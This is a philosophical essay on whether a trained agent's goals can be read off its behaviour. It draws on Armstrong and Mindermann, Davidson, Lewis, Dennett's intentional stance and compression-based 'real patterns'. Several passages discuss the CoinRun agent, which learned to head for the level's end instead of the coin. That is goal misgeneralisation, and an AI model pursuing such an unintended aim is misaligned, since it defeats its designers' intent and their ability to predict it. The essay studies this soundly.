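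When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given any planner and reward that together fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the policy with very little extra code. A little more code turns the policy into any of the three odd pairs. A sensible pair can therefore be at most slightly simpler than the odd ones. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so preferring simplicity hardly helps distinguish an agent's goal from its exact opposite.

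"Small" depends on the programming language, and one could design a language that makes a favoured pair very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, which nobody has managed to define. They also conjecture that the sensible pair for a human is much longer than the odd ones, because it would have to specify every bias and its exact strength. This may well be false for a small trained agent, whose sensible pair could be short, but the sensible and odd pairs would then be about equally simple, so simplicity still would not favour the sensible one.

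### Experiments

Most practical disagreements about a model's goal are less extreme. Rival goals usually favour different actions in some situation, and experimenters can try to create that situation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives a general framework for explaining why combining behaviour from several tasks narrows down the possible rewards.

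In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an agent's behaviour in familiar settings determines its choices in new ones. They assume that the agent has a model of cause and effect, that it chooses the action that is best according to that model, and that the model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in training. In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and patients' blood pressure also affects whether they recover. They ask what the system would do if another drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at a given level.

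In one example, two causal models agree exactly about what each treatment does in training but disagree about what happens when blood pressure is fixed. In one model, the first treatment then works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The system could have learned either model, so its past behaviour doesn't show which treatment it would choose with blood pressure fixed. The observer knows exactly what the system is trying to achieve, but not what it believes.

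Bellot and colleagues prove that watching the system in more experimental settings narrows the range of possibilities, and sometimes rules out a choice altogether. If observers know that something about the environment will change but not how, they can't rule out anything. Nor can they if the system is pursuing something other than the outcome they measure, unless they can assume some connection between the two. The proofs also cover fairness. Bellot and colleagues count a system as intending to be fair if, by its own model, belonging to a different group would not change how well a person did. The system's behaviour in training is always compatible with this intention, so it can never show that the system intends to be unfair.

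Experiments of this kind reduce underdetermination, but they cannot distinguish the three agents in the junction example, which act alike in every experiment. Nor can an experiment decide between two ascriptions if there is no fact about which is correct.

### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, since detailed knowledge of their beliefs can't be part of the evidence. He drew an analogy with decision theory. An observer can't tell from one choice, such as walking away from water, whether someone isn't thirsty or thinks the water is poisoned, but can tell from many choices if they form a consistent pattern. Davidson's view is holistic in the sense that evidence bears on a whole set of ascriptions rather than on one at a time.

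Davidson called the interpreter's guiding assumption charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, the assumption that people are mostly consistent, and correspondence, the assumption that they are mostly right about the world around them.

At the junction, coherence excludes an agent that always does what it judges worst. It also counts against an agent with no preference, which would have no reason to always go right. Correspondence is needed to exclude an agent that wants to go left but always mistakes right for left, since that agent would be perfectly coherent and would go right every time.

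Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because nobody could learn them from observation. They infer that people must share some of them, given how often people agree about what others want and where they go wrong. If charity is only a useful habit, it helps us choose an interpretation but doesn't make that interpretation true. Davidson held the stronger view that treating a creature as largely rational is part of ascribing beliefs and wants to it at all. On that view, charity limits which interpretations can be correct, which rules out the self-defeating agent and removes some of the apparent indeterminacy.

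An interpreter who is too charitable can never attribute a mistake to anyone. When a chess player walks into a simple trap, the interpreter has to be able to say that the player did not want to lose. But people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people gave different answers about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

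### All the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out from scratch his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. The interpreter may use facts about every particle of Karl's body, his physical history, what causes what, and what would have happened otherwise. Davidson's interpreter, as Chalmers points out, may use only behaviour.

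Lewis then adds the constraint that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational, meaning that it serves those desires given those beliefs. They should also be roughly the ones we would have had in his place. Lewis prefers to settle these attitudes before turning to Karl's language, so the first step of his method could apply to an agent that doesn't speak.

Behaviour at the junction underdetermines whether an agent has a preference, but facts about its mechanism resolve the question. Suppose one program stores a score for each direction and takes the higher. If an engineer raises the score for left above the score for right, the program turns left. Another program contains only the instruction "go right", so it has no score to change. The two programs behave identically at every junction, but their behaviour has different causes.

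Those facts do less to separate an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises the negative of that reward. A program might store costs and choose the option with the lowest. Nobody would conclude that it was defeating its own purposes, because engineers convert rewards to costs by changing a sign. Lewis's demand for rational behaviour decides between the two interpretations here, rather than a further physical fact. If all the physical facts were known and two interpretations still satisfied every constraint equally well, it would be indeterminate which was correct.

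It is also unclear how to apply some of Lewis's constraints to trained models. Imagining what we would want in a model's place is no more reliable than empathy was with the maze agents. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) thought he had stated the problem too individualistically, because others of Karl's kind also matter to how we interpret him. For a trained agent, the relevant kind might be its exact copies, or every agent that the same training process could have produced. The choice matters because maze agents that differed only in their random seed preferred different objects.

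Lewis did not think anyone would ever have such complete knowledge of Karl, but engineers come close to having it for a neural network. Chalmers calls the corresponding task computational interpretation. Having this knowledge does not settle whether anyone can work out a network's goal from it.

### Temperature scales

Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would survive but denied that it mattered. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody infers from this that there is no fact about how cold it is. Similarly, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the numbers −17, −2 and 13 describe equally well how much someone values three options, because in both sets the middle option lies halfway between the other two. On this view, the real facts are those that all the acceptable descriptions share.

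The comparison with temperature scales fits some of the mathematical results very well. Rescaling a reward, or adding bonuses and penalties that always cancel out, changes the numbers without changing which policies are best. An exact rule converts one version into another, as with temperatures. The rewards seem to describe different goals only if one considers each bonus or penalty separately, for example by noticing the bonus for entering a room and overlooking the penalty for leaving it.

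The analogy with temperature scales suits Quine's translation manuals less well. He thought that two manuals might translate the same sentence into two English sentences, one true and the other false, whereas 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit never conflict. Quine was willing to say that the conflict is only between parts "seen without the wholes", but he thought it still deserved notice because people take single sentences to have meanings of their own.

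The difficulty in ascribing goals is deciding which interpretations are acceptable. If any planner will do, any reward fits any policy, so the acceptable interpretations agree on the agent's behaviour but on no goal. If they must instead treat the agent as an optimiser, and constant rewards don't count, then observing it under every possible set of rules for how its world responds would leave only harmless differences of scale, as Armstrong and Mindermann report from earlier work. How much of a goal is real therefore depends on how rational an interpreter must take the agent to be. *Measuring the Mental*, an article on the arguments for and against Davidson's analogy, similarly traces much of the indeterminacy of meaning to the indeterminacy of rationality.

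## Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett studied under Quine at Harvard and shared his doubt that there is always one correct interpretation of a speaker or an agent. Quine saw talk of belief and desire as a kind of acting, but Dennett treated it as a method of prediction, with a computer as one of his first examples, and judged it by how well it works.

### One chess computer, three predictions

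Suppose a player has left a knight where a chess program could take it, but the program would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. The player wants to know whether the program will take the knight. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three ways to predict what such a machine will do, which he calls stances.

From the *physical stance*, the player would predict the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the electrical energy from the keyboard through every component until the machine printed the move. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice. The physical stance is most useful when something has gone wrong. For example, anyone can predict that an unplugged computer won't print a move.

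From the *design stance*, the player would assume that the machine works as its designers intended. With a copy of the program, the player could follow its instructions by hand to work out the move, without knowing anything about the hardware. People take this stance when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set on the dial, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if a part breaks.

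From the *intentional stance*, the player asks what it would be rational for the program to do, given its goal of winning, the rules of chess and its information about the board. A rook is worth more than a knight, so a program that can foresee the loss won't take the knight. This prediction takes seconds, but it assumes the design is good as well as intact, so it fails if the program doesn't look far enough ahead.

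In 1971, Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player who takes the intentional stance can seldom predict the exact move, but can rule out most legal moves, because only a few have any merit in a typical position. Dennett remarked that a player can always refuse to take this stance towards the machine "and accept its checkmates".

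### What a system ought to believe and want

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the intentional strategy as a procedure.

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

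Dennett's rule for the second step is to ascribe to the system, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A person in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but normally has no interest in it and so forms no belief about it. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because he heard it from a friend he rightly thinks is clever and honest.

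The third step is to ascribe basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort, along with desires for whatever the system believes will help it satisfy them. Very specific desires generally require language. For example, nobody would have grounds for ascribing a desire for exactly a two-egg mushroom omelette to a diner without hearing the diner order one.

Dennett applies the method to a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. An observer assumes that the mouse believes the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and that it wants to eat and avoid danger, and so predicts that it will go for the cheese. The observer doesn't need to know anything about the mouse's brain or training, but does have to assume that the mouse draws conclusions from its beliefs. If the mouse could believe that there is a cat on the left, and that it had better not go left if there is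 a cat there, and still go left, the observer could not predict anything by ascribing these beliefs to it.

Dennett's rationality assumption is that a system believes and wants what it ought to, given its situation, and acts accordingly. An observer starts by assuming perfect rationality, then assumes less when the system does badly. For living things, Dennett grounds the "ought" in natural selection.

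### From successful prediction to belief

An intentional system is one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, predict and explain by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), which summarises his 1987 book, adds that a system can qualify "whatever its innards". In 1971 he said that a system could meet this definition without *really* having beliefs and desires. By 1981 he had dropped this caveat, and held that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great variety by ascribing beliefs and desires is a believer in the fullest sense.

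1. The intentional strategy predicts the behaviour of some systems reliably, in many situations, and gives predictions that observers did not already have.
2. Whether the strategy would succeed with a given system is an objective matter, and does not depend on whether anyone tries it.
3. There is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being a system with which the strategy succeeds in this way.
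4. So these systems really have beliefs and desires, and each has the ones that appear in the most predictive interpretation of it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the obvious objection is that this premise would make too many things count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett raises the objection himself, using the lectern at which he is speaking as his example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. The first premise excludes the lectern, because everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and Dennett chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same reply applies to the brick, whose reward is perfectly maximised.

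The thermostat is harder to exclude. One can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, and this is useful to someone who knows nothing about its mechanism. Dennett accepts that the thermostat therefore counts as having beliefs. He thinks any attempt to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did would either never end or stop at an arbitrary point. He prefers to say that the systems differ in degree, though enormously.

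He explains the difference by asking what the thermostat's beliefs are about. The same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different equipment, so nothing in its organisation concerns heat in particular. Engineers could let it see whether people in the room are shivering, teach it enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and have it buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, and Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and this room.

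For Dennett, a system therefore need not have inner representations before we can ascribe beliefs to it. Once the intentional strategy works on a system, investigators try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. A state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour. Dennett still expects versatile behaviour to require a complex interior, since a jelly could not produce it.

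Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would not ascribe thoughts or wants to a thermostat. Under his "unity condition", ascribing them is legitimate only if they unite episodes of behaviour that nothing simpler unites. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A rule linking one stimulus to one movement covers everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. An animal that gets food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells, can meet the condition, because the episodes may have nothing in common except that each would normally bring it food.

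Bennett's condition seems to be an improvement. It keeps most of what Dennett wants, including differences of degree, and it explains why a thermostat seems a poor candidate, since one rule about temperature and a switch covers all its behaviour.

### The super-physicist

Engineers can predict what a thermostat will do without ascribing beliefs to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked what would follow if Martians could predict people in the same way. Suppose the Martians are such good physicists that they can follow every particle on Wall Street and calculate the closing share prices days in advance. If people have beliefs only because it helps to treat them as believers, then it seems that, for the Martians, people have no beliefs.

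Dennett replies that the Martians would still be missing something objective. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But he or countless other people could have placed the order using countless other movements and sounds, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they don't understand the market, just as someone who thinks only one make of spark plug could work doesn't understand engines.

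Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, repeating that the caller is coming home early with the boss and asking for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate the whole journey, including how the driver will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success without such calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

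The example strongly supports the second premise. The Martian could calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled differently, but he would have to group the successful calls as orders for shares to notice what they all have in common. Dennett also concedes that beings who predict and communicate must see themselves as intentional systems, so these Martians have the concepts of belief and desire but fail to apply them to people.

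Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, find it mysterious "how you could make facts out of stances". Dennett answers that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works does not depend on that choice. Bennett accepts this answer but thinks Dennett should drop the word "stance" because it makes him sound less of a realist than he is. Dennett still needed to say which patterns count as real, and he later offered a criterion based on how much a pattern compresses the data.

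The example gives less support to the third premise, because the pattern in a person's behaviour might be real without being all there is to having beliefs. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, turns to a case where Dennett had admitted that we would have to think again about some "people" if they turned out to be puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich uses this admission against him, since the intentional strategy would still predict the puppets' behaviour as well as ever. One could reply that the beliefs belong to the Martians, but then the source of the behaviour matters as well as the pattern in it. An account of goals could accept this without requiring an inner representation, because where behaviour comes from is a question about how a system is organised.

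### Agents that make mistakes

Stich's main objection is that people are not rational. An ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. An astronaut who miscalculates a setting and sends his craft into a spin fails to meet either standard, yet nobody finds it puzzling to say what he believed. People also want things they ought not to want. Stich describes a man who buys and eats a chocolate bar even though he knows it will give him a week of painful hives.

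Dennett suggested that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person didn't know or didn't want, and question their rationality only later. Stich thinks this is wrong about familiar mistakes. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums. He doesn't conclude that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that the boy is a cheat.

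According to Stich, Dennett wavers between two responses. On the hard line, he keeps the ideal and holds that there is no coherent account of what people believe where they fall short of it. On the soft line, he allows theories of imperfect agents with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning. In 1971 Dennett resisted the soft line by comparing it to a rule that a chess game is legal if it contains no more than a set number of illegal moves. Poor players may overlook several illegal moves, but they are still trying to play by the ordinary rules.

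Dennett replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He explained that he used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, not to mean perfectly logical. He also discussed the boy at the lemonade stand. We expect the boy to be surprised when we point out his mistake, which makes sense only if he believes he gave the right change. But if we ask exactly which beliefs about coins and subtraction led him to the wrong amount, there may be no answer. To explain the mistake, we would have to study how he does sums, which means moving to the design stance.

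This is a fair account of slips, but it weakens the rationality assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any goal fits any behaviour if the observer may assume any pattern of mistakes. An observer who allows an agent to be a little irrational therefore needs independent evidence about the kinds of mistakes it makes. Otherwise, the observer can explain away any failed prediction and keep the ascribed goal. Stich himself proposes that we measure others against ourselves, which explains why we understand familiar errors and find alien ones baffling. That would be a poor standard for an agent whose errors are unlike ours.

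### The stances and a trained network

A design, in Dennett's sense, divides a system into parts with functions, so engineers who have all of a network's parameters still don't have a design for it. Dennett noted in 1971 that some diagrams don't show what their elements are for, and a list of parameters has the same limitation. The parameters determine the CoinRun agent's next move, but they don't show which part of the network detects enemies, or whether any single part does.

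Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, points out that "design stance" covers two kinds of prediction. Someone who has never looked inside a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound when there is smoke, because that is what it is for, while someone with a circuit diagram can predict from how the device is supposed to work. The first kind is risky for complicated tasks, since knowing only that a computer is designed to win at chess is a poor guide to whether it will. Yet it is often the only kind available for a newly trained network. If the CoinRun agent is for getting the coin, we would predict that it goes to the coin wherever the coin is, but the agent usually ran past it.

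The CoinRun agent played as skilfully as before and nothing in it had broken, although a breakdown is the usual diagnosis when a prediction from the design stance fails. The intentional stance describes the agent better, as having correct beliefs about the enemies and obstacles, acting sensibly on those beliefs, and wanting something other than the coin. From this description, an observer can predict that in an unfamiliar level the agent will avoid the next enemy and ignore the next coin. The idea of goal misgeneralisation depends on this distinction between an agent's skill and its aim.

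But Dennett's procedure would not have revealed the aim in advance. Its third step ascribes the desires a system ought to have, given its purpose, and for this agent the obvious one was a desire for the coin. Anyone who followed the procedure before the test would have made the same mistake as someone who predicted from the training objective. Observers ascribed the goal of reaching "the end of the level" only after watching where the agent went. They were right to revise the ascription, but a goal chosen to fit behaviour already seen is no better than the one ascribed to the lectern until it predicts something new. The ascription "It wants to reach the end wall" did so, but the test with the permeable wall proved it wrong.

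Bennett's condition also challenges this ascription. If "go right, and jump if anything is in the way" described everything the agent did, saying that it wants something would add nothing. We would have better reason to ascribe wants to an agent that reached the same object by different routes in different mazes.

Millikan also points out that any record of behaviour covers only a tiny part of what a rational agent would do, and that a system can look rational for a while and then stop in many ways. She compares the observer to someone who notices that a few ink marks on the corner of a sheet of paper resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. The resemblance would be no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm, unless someone had drawn a map. For animals, she thinks natural selection has the mapmaker's role, so an observer who expects them to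 keep behaving rationally is relying on a belief about their history.

A trained network's history is its training, which favoured whatever earned reward in the training levels. This gives good reason to expect competent behaviour in similar levels, but weaker reason to expect it in different ones. The agent that kept jumping at the right-hand wall was no longer doing anything that made sense for an agent trying to reach the coin or the end of the level. Treating a network as a rational agent gives quick predictions where no other method is practical, but an observer may trust those predictions most in new situations, where the network's training gives the least reason to expect them to hold.

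### Where Dennett departs from Quine

Quine's speaker imagines being the mouse, while Dennett's observer asks what a rational agent in the mouse's position would do. Dennett calls these the projective and the normative principle in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), in a passage that Fodor and Lepore quote. The normative principle looks more promising for machines, because it doesn't require the observer to resemble the system. Dennett says we could use it on creatures from another planet without supposing that they share any human hopes or pleasures. But it does require knowing what the system can perceive. An observer who doesn't know how the maze agents perceive colour will still say that they want something yellow.

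Dennett agrees with Quine that two interpretations of someone may be equally good, and that there is then no further fact about which is right. Quine's argument, if sound, makes translation indeterminate everywhere, but Dennett thinks the possibility of radically different interpretations predicting a human being equally well is practically negligible. He compares interpretation to deciphering a coded message, where a longer message is less likely to be decipherable in two unrelated ways. Millikan complains that Dennett wavers, writing in one place that there *may* be no deeper facts to settle the matter and in another that there are none.

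Dennett differs most clearly from Quine on whether science can use intentional language. Quine was troubled that behaviour reveals a creature's beliefs only to someone who already knows its desires, and reveals its desires only to someone who already knows its beliefs. Dennett thinks we can escape this circle in the long run, because creatures generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. Scientists can therefore use intentional language, as long as they treat it as a loan of intelligence. A biologist who describes a nerve as sending a message takes out such a loan by assuming that something understands the message. To repay it, the biologist has to find a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything.

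Dennett thought Quine banned intentional language from science because he feared that nobody could ever explain the rationality it assumes. As evidence that this can be done, Dennett cited research in artificial intelligence. AI researchers begin with a problem in intentional terms, such as how to get a chess computer to consider the right information, and end with a program. Economists and game theorists also use intentional language. Dennett thought they could do so legitimately without explaining rationality, because they study what rational agents would do and leave that explanation to psychology.

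He did not think that intentional prediction could replace this work. If someone asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, he would bet that more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. But this prediction doesn't rely on any particular account of how mathematicians multiply, so its success can't confirm one. Similarly, if we correctly predict a network's behaviour by ascribing a goal to it, that success doesn't show which mechanism produces the behaviour, or whether any part of that mechanism represents the goal.

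Even when Quine later took a friendlier view of mental terms, he found no productive connection between them and natural science. Dennett thought science could make such a connection by explaining the intelligence a psychological theory assumes in terms of mechanisms that have none.

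## When a pattern of behaviour counts as real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity to answer the objection that a goal that need not correspond to any particular mechanism exists only in the mind of the person who ascribes it. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody will find by cutting an object open, but it is very useful for working out whether the object will topple. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. He thinks good abstractions, unlike idle ones, help us describe patterns that exist whether or not anyone has noticed them.

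### Bars and noise

Dennett's simplest example is a set of six pictures, which he calls frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes a line of five black squares. Random noise then spoils some of the dots, more in some frames than in others. In the cleanest frame the squares are almost perfect. In two others the noise level is 25%. In the noisiest, nobody could tell that there had been squares.

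Dennett denies that the noisiest frame still contains the pattern, because he thinks an observer must in principle be able to recognise a pattern. To make this precise, he asks how much information it would take to send each frame to someone else. The sender can always list the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. For the cleanest frame, it is much shorter to say "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots". For the noisiest frame, there are so many exceptions to list that this description is no shorter than the bit map.

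Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it", where the bit map is a full listing of the data. He draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than a full listing reproduces it.

The last clause is Dennett's answer to the objection that patterns exist only in the observer's mind. If someone converted a noisy frame into hexadecimal digits, people would see no pattern in it, but the short description would still exist. Similarly, expert chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance because their training lets them see patterns that are already on the board. Novices miss these patterns and find the position as hard to remember as randomly placed pieces.

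### Gliders and a chess player

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every future state of the grid without error.

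The glider, an arrangement of five cells, reappears after four ticks a little further along a diagonal. The eater, another arrangement, can destroy a glider and then repair itself. Strictly speaking, nothing on the grid moves, because cells only switch on or off. But an observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict what large arrangements will do without calculating every cell. These predictions are slightly risky, since stray debris can break a glider.

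In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts and have it play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

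The example shows that describing a system in terms of goals can be very useful even to someone who knows all the physics. It does not show that a pattern can be real when nothing inside the system resembles it, because this machine has a chess program inside it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, in a cleaner form, as structures in the brain.

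Dennett replies with a second set of frames. He scattered black dots most densely around five centres, then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step specified bars with sharp edges. In the same way, orderly behaviour might result from many small processes, none of which contains the rule that describes the behaviour. The frames show only that this is possible, and research is needed to find out whether it is true of a given animal or network.

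### A thousand moves

Suppose a mouse makes a thousand choices between left and right in a series of mazes. One observer wants to tell another, who already has plans of the mazes, what the mouse did. Listing every move takes 1,000 bits, one per move. Alternatively, the observer can send the rule "it heads for the cheese" and a list of the exceptions.

If the rule predicts 95% of the moves, there are 50 exceptions. It takes ten bits to give the number of a move, so a plain list of exceptions takes 500 bits. A better code takes fewer, because the order of the list doesn't matter. If a share *p* of *n* moves are exceptions, and they follow no pattern of their own, the best code needs about

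n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

For 1,000 moves and 5% exceptions, that is 1,000 × (0.216 + 0.070), or about 286 bits. The observer also has to state the rule, and "it heads for the cheese" takes 184 bits at eight bits per character, which brings the total to 470. The saving shrinks quickly as the rule makes more errors.

| Moves the rule gets wrong | Bits to record the exceptions | Bits saved, before stating the rule |
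|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 919 |
| 5% | 286 | 714 |
| 10% | 469 | 531 |
| 25% | 811 | 189 |
| 40% | 971 | 29 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 |

If the rule is wrong 25% of the time, the whole message takes 995 bits, so the saving is hardly worthwhile. At 40%, the message is longer than the bit map. As the error rate rises above 50%, the saving grows again, because the observer can reverse the rule and say that the mouse avoids the cheese.

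This test rules out ascribing a goal to a brick just because there is a reward function that it perfectly maximises. "It wants to do whatever it does" fits all thousand moves, but the observer would still have to list each one.

If the cheese was the only yellow object in every maze, the rule "It heads for the yellow object" makes the same predictions, with the same 50 exceptions, and saves just as many bits, apart from a small difference in the length of the rule itself. Both rules describe a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. An experimenter could separate them by running another thousand trials with white cheese on one side and a yellow block on the other. If the mouse takes the cheese in 95% of these trials, listing the exceptions to the cheese rule takes about 573 bits for all 2,000 moves. The yellow rule is right exactly half the time overall, so it saves no bits.

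The CoinRun agent's training levels were like the first thousand trials. Both "it heads for the coin" and "it heads for the right-hand end" described real patterns in what the agent did there. Only the second pattern continued when the researchers moved the coin.

### Two interpreters

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is more complicated but fails only 5% of the time. Brown may say that his is the real pattern, but Jones can reply that he is getting just as rich with less work. By contrast, Dennett says that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but never by betting on them.

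Dennett then imagines Brown and Jones interpreting a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline, and both men predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes disagree about what she will do. Brown might even predict that she will kill herself when Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones can put his error down to noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order the steak. Dennett holds that if each man is right in some of these disagreements, and neither can find a pattern in his errors, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true one.

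This is a large concession to Quine, since even interpretations that agree in outline could still disagree about important cases. Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius doesn't cover this kind of indeterminacy, because using a different temperature scale would never lead someone to bet differently on the weather.

Even if there is no fact about exactly what Ella wants, there may still be a best way to predict her. Suppose two rules each predict about 950 of a thousand moves correctly. They disagree about 60 moves, of which each gets 30 right, and both get another 20 wrong. Someone who knows both rules can rely on them where they agree and treat the other 60 moves as coin tosses. Recording all the moves then takes about 200 bits instead of 286, so using both rules is better than using either alone if the second rule takes fewer than about 86 bits to state.

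The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* describes a more general result for random processes, as opposed to single records of them. Each process provably has only one minimal model that predicts as well as the signal allows, apart from differences that have probability zero. But that model consists of states and probabilities, which someone would still have to interpret in terms of beliefs and desires. This complicates Dennett's earlier claim that a system has the beliefs and desires in its most predictive interpretation. The best predictor of Ella might draw on both Brown's account and Jones's without implying that either is correct.

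### Which data, and in which language?

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that Dennett's criterion can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. McAllister reasons that since the world produced all of the data, something in the world must have produced each component, so every pattern is real.

This doesn't follow. A bathroom scale's reading of seventy kilograms can be split into thirty plus forty, but that is no reason to think that something weighing thirty kilograms is standing on it. Dennett's criterion also excludes most arbitrary patterns, because stating them takes as many bits as they save.

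McAllister has a better argument: how well a pattern compresses the data depends on what other causes are at work. The same cause can leave the same trace in two experiments but be easy to find in one and obscured by other causes in the other. For example, the mouse might want cheese as much as ever but seldom go for it in mazes full of cats. The pattern "it heads for the cheese" would then compress the data little or not at all. Poor compression is therefore weak evidence that a goal is absent, and a claim of good compression should specify the situations in which the observer collected the data.

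The result also depends on what the observer records. To an observer without the plans of the mazes, the mouse's left and right turns might look random. If two programs make the same moves by different calculations, an observer who records only the moves will not be able to tell them apart, though one who records their intermediate steps might.

The choice of description language matters too. Dennett considers someone who gets round his criterion by calling the frames A to F, which takes only a few bits. He replies that the names must belong to a system that could name any frame, and such a system needs 900 bits per name for frames of 900 dots. The reply is good as long as nobody designs the language after seeing the data. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as the data grow.

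But a fixed amount can determine the choice between two goals that save equally. "It heads for the cheese" is shorter than "it heads for the yellow object" but longer than "it heads for yellow". The cheese description also relies on a reader who can recognise cheese. A computer program would have to specify how to detect it, which would take far more code than detecting a colour. In such a program, the shortest description for the maze agents would be "bright in the red channel". An observer who relies on ordinary English will tend to favour goals that are easy for people to describe.

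Another worry is that compression alone is no reason to mention a goal. A lectern's behaviour compresses almost perfectly, but "it wants to stay put" describes that behaviour no better than "it stays put". McAllister discusses a stricter test by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, which roughly requires that no simpler real pattern would give the same predictions. This test resembles Bennett's condition for ascribing wants, and it rules out ascribing one to the lectern. McAllister objects that it allows only one real pattern in each set of data. Oceanographers, for example, find several in measurements of sea level, including a bulge at the equator due to the Earth's rotation and smaller variations due to tides and winds. For goals, it seems enough to require that a description that mentions a goal do better than any that doesn't.

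### Interpretation and cause

Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021) questions whether simple, high-level models are compressed descriptions at all, and argues that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's reasons for thinking they are. One difficulty is that you can recover the original from a compressed file, but you can't recover how the mouse moved its legs from "it heads for the cheese". The rule compresses the list of lefts and rights, but it is short partly because it leaves out nearly everything else about the mouse. Similarly, an observer of the chess player in the Game of Life couldn't get from a predicted move back to the cells without a scheme specifying which arrangements of cells count as which moves.

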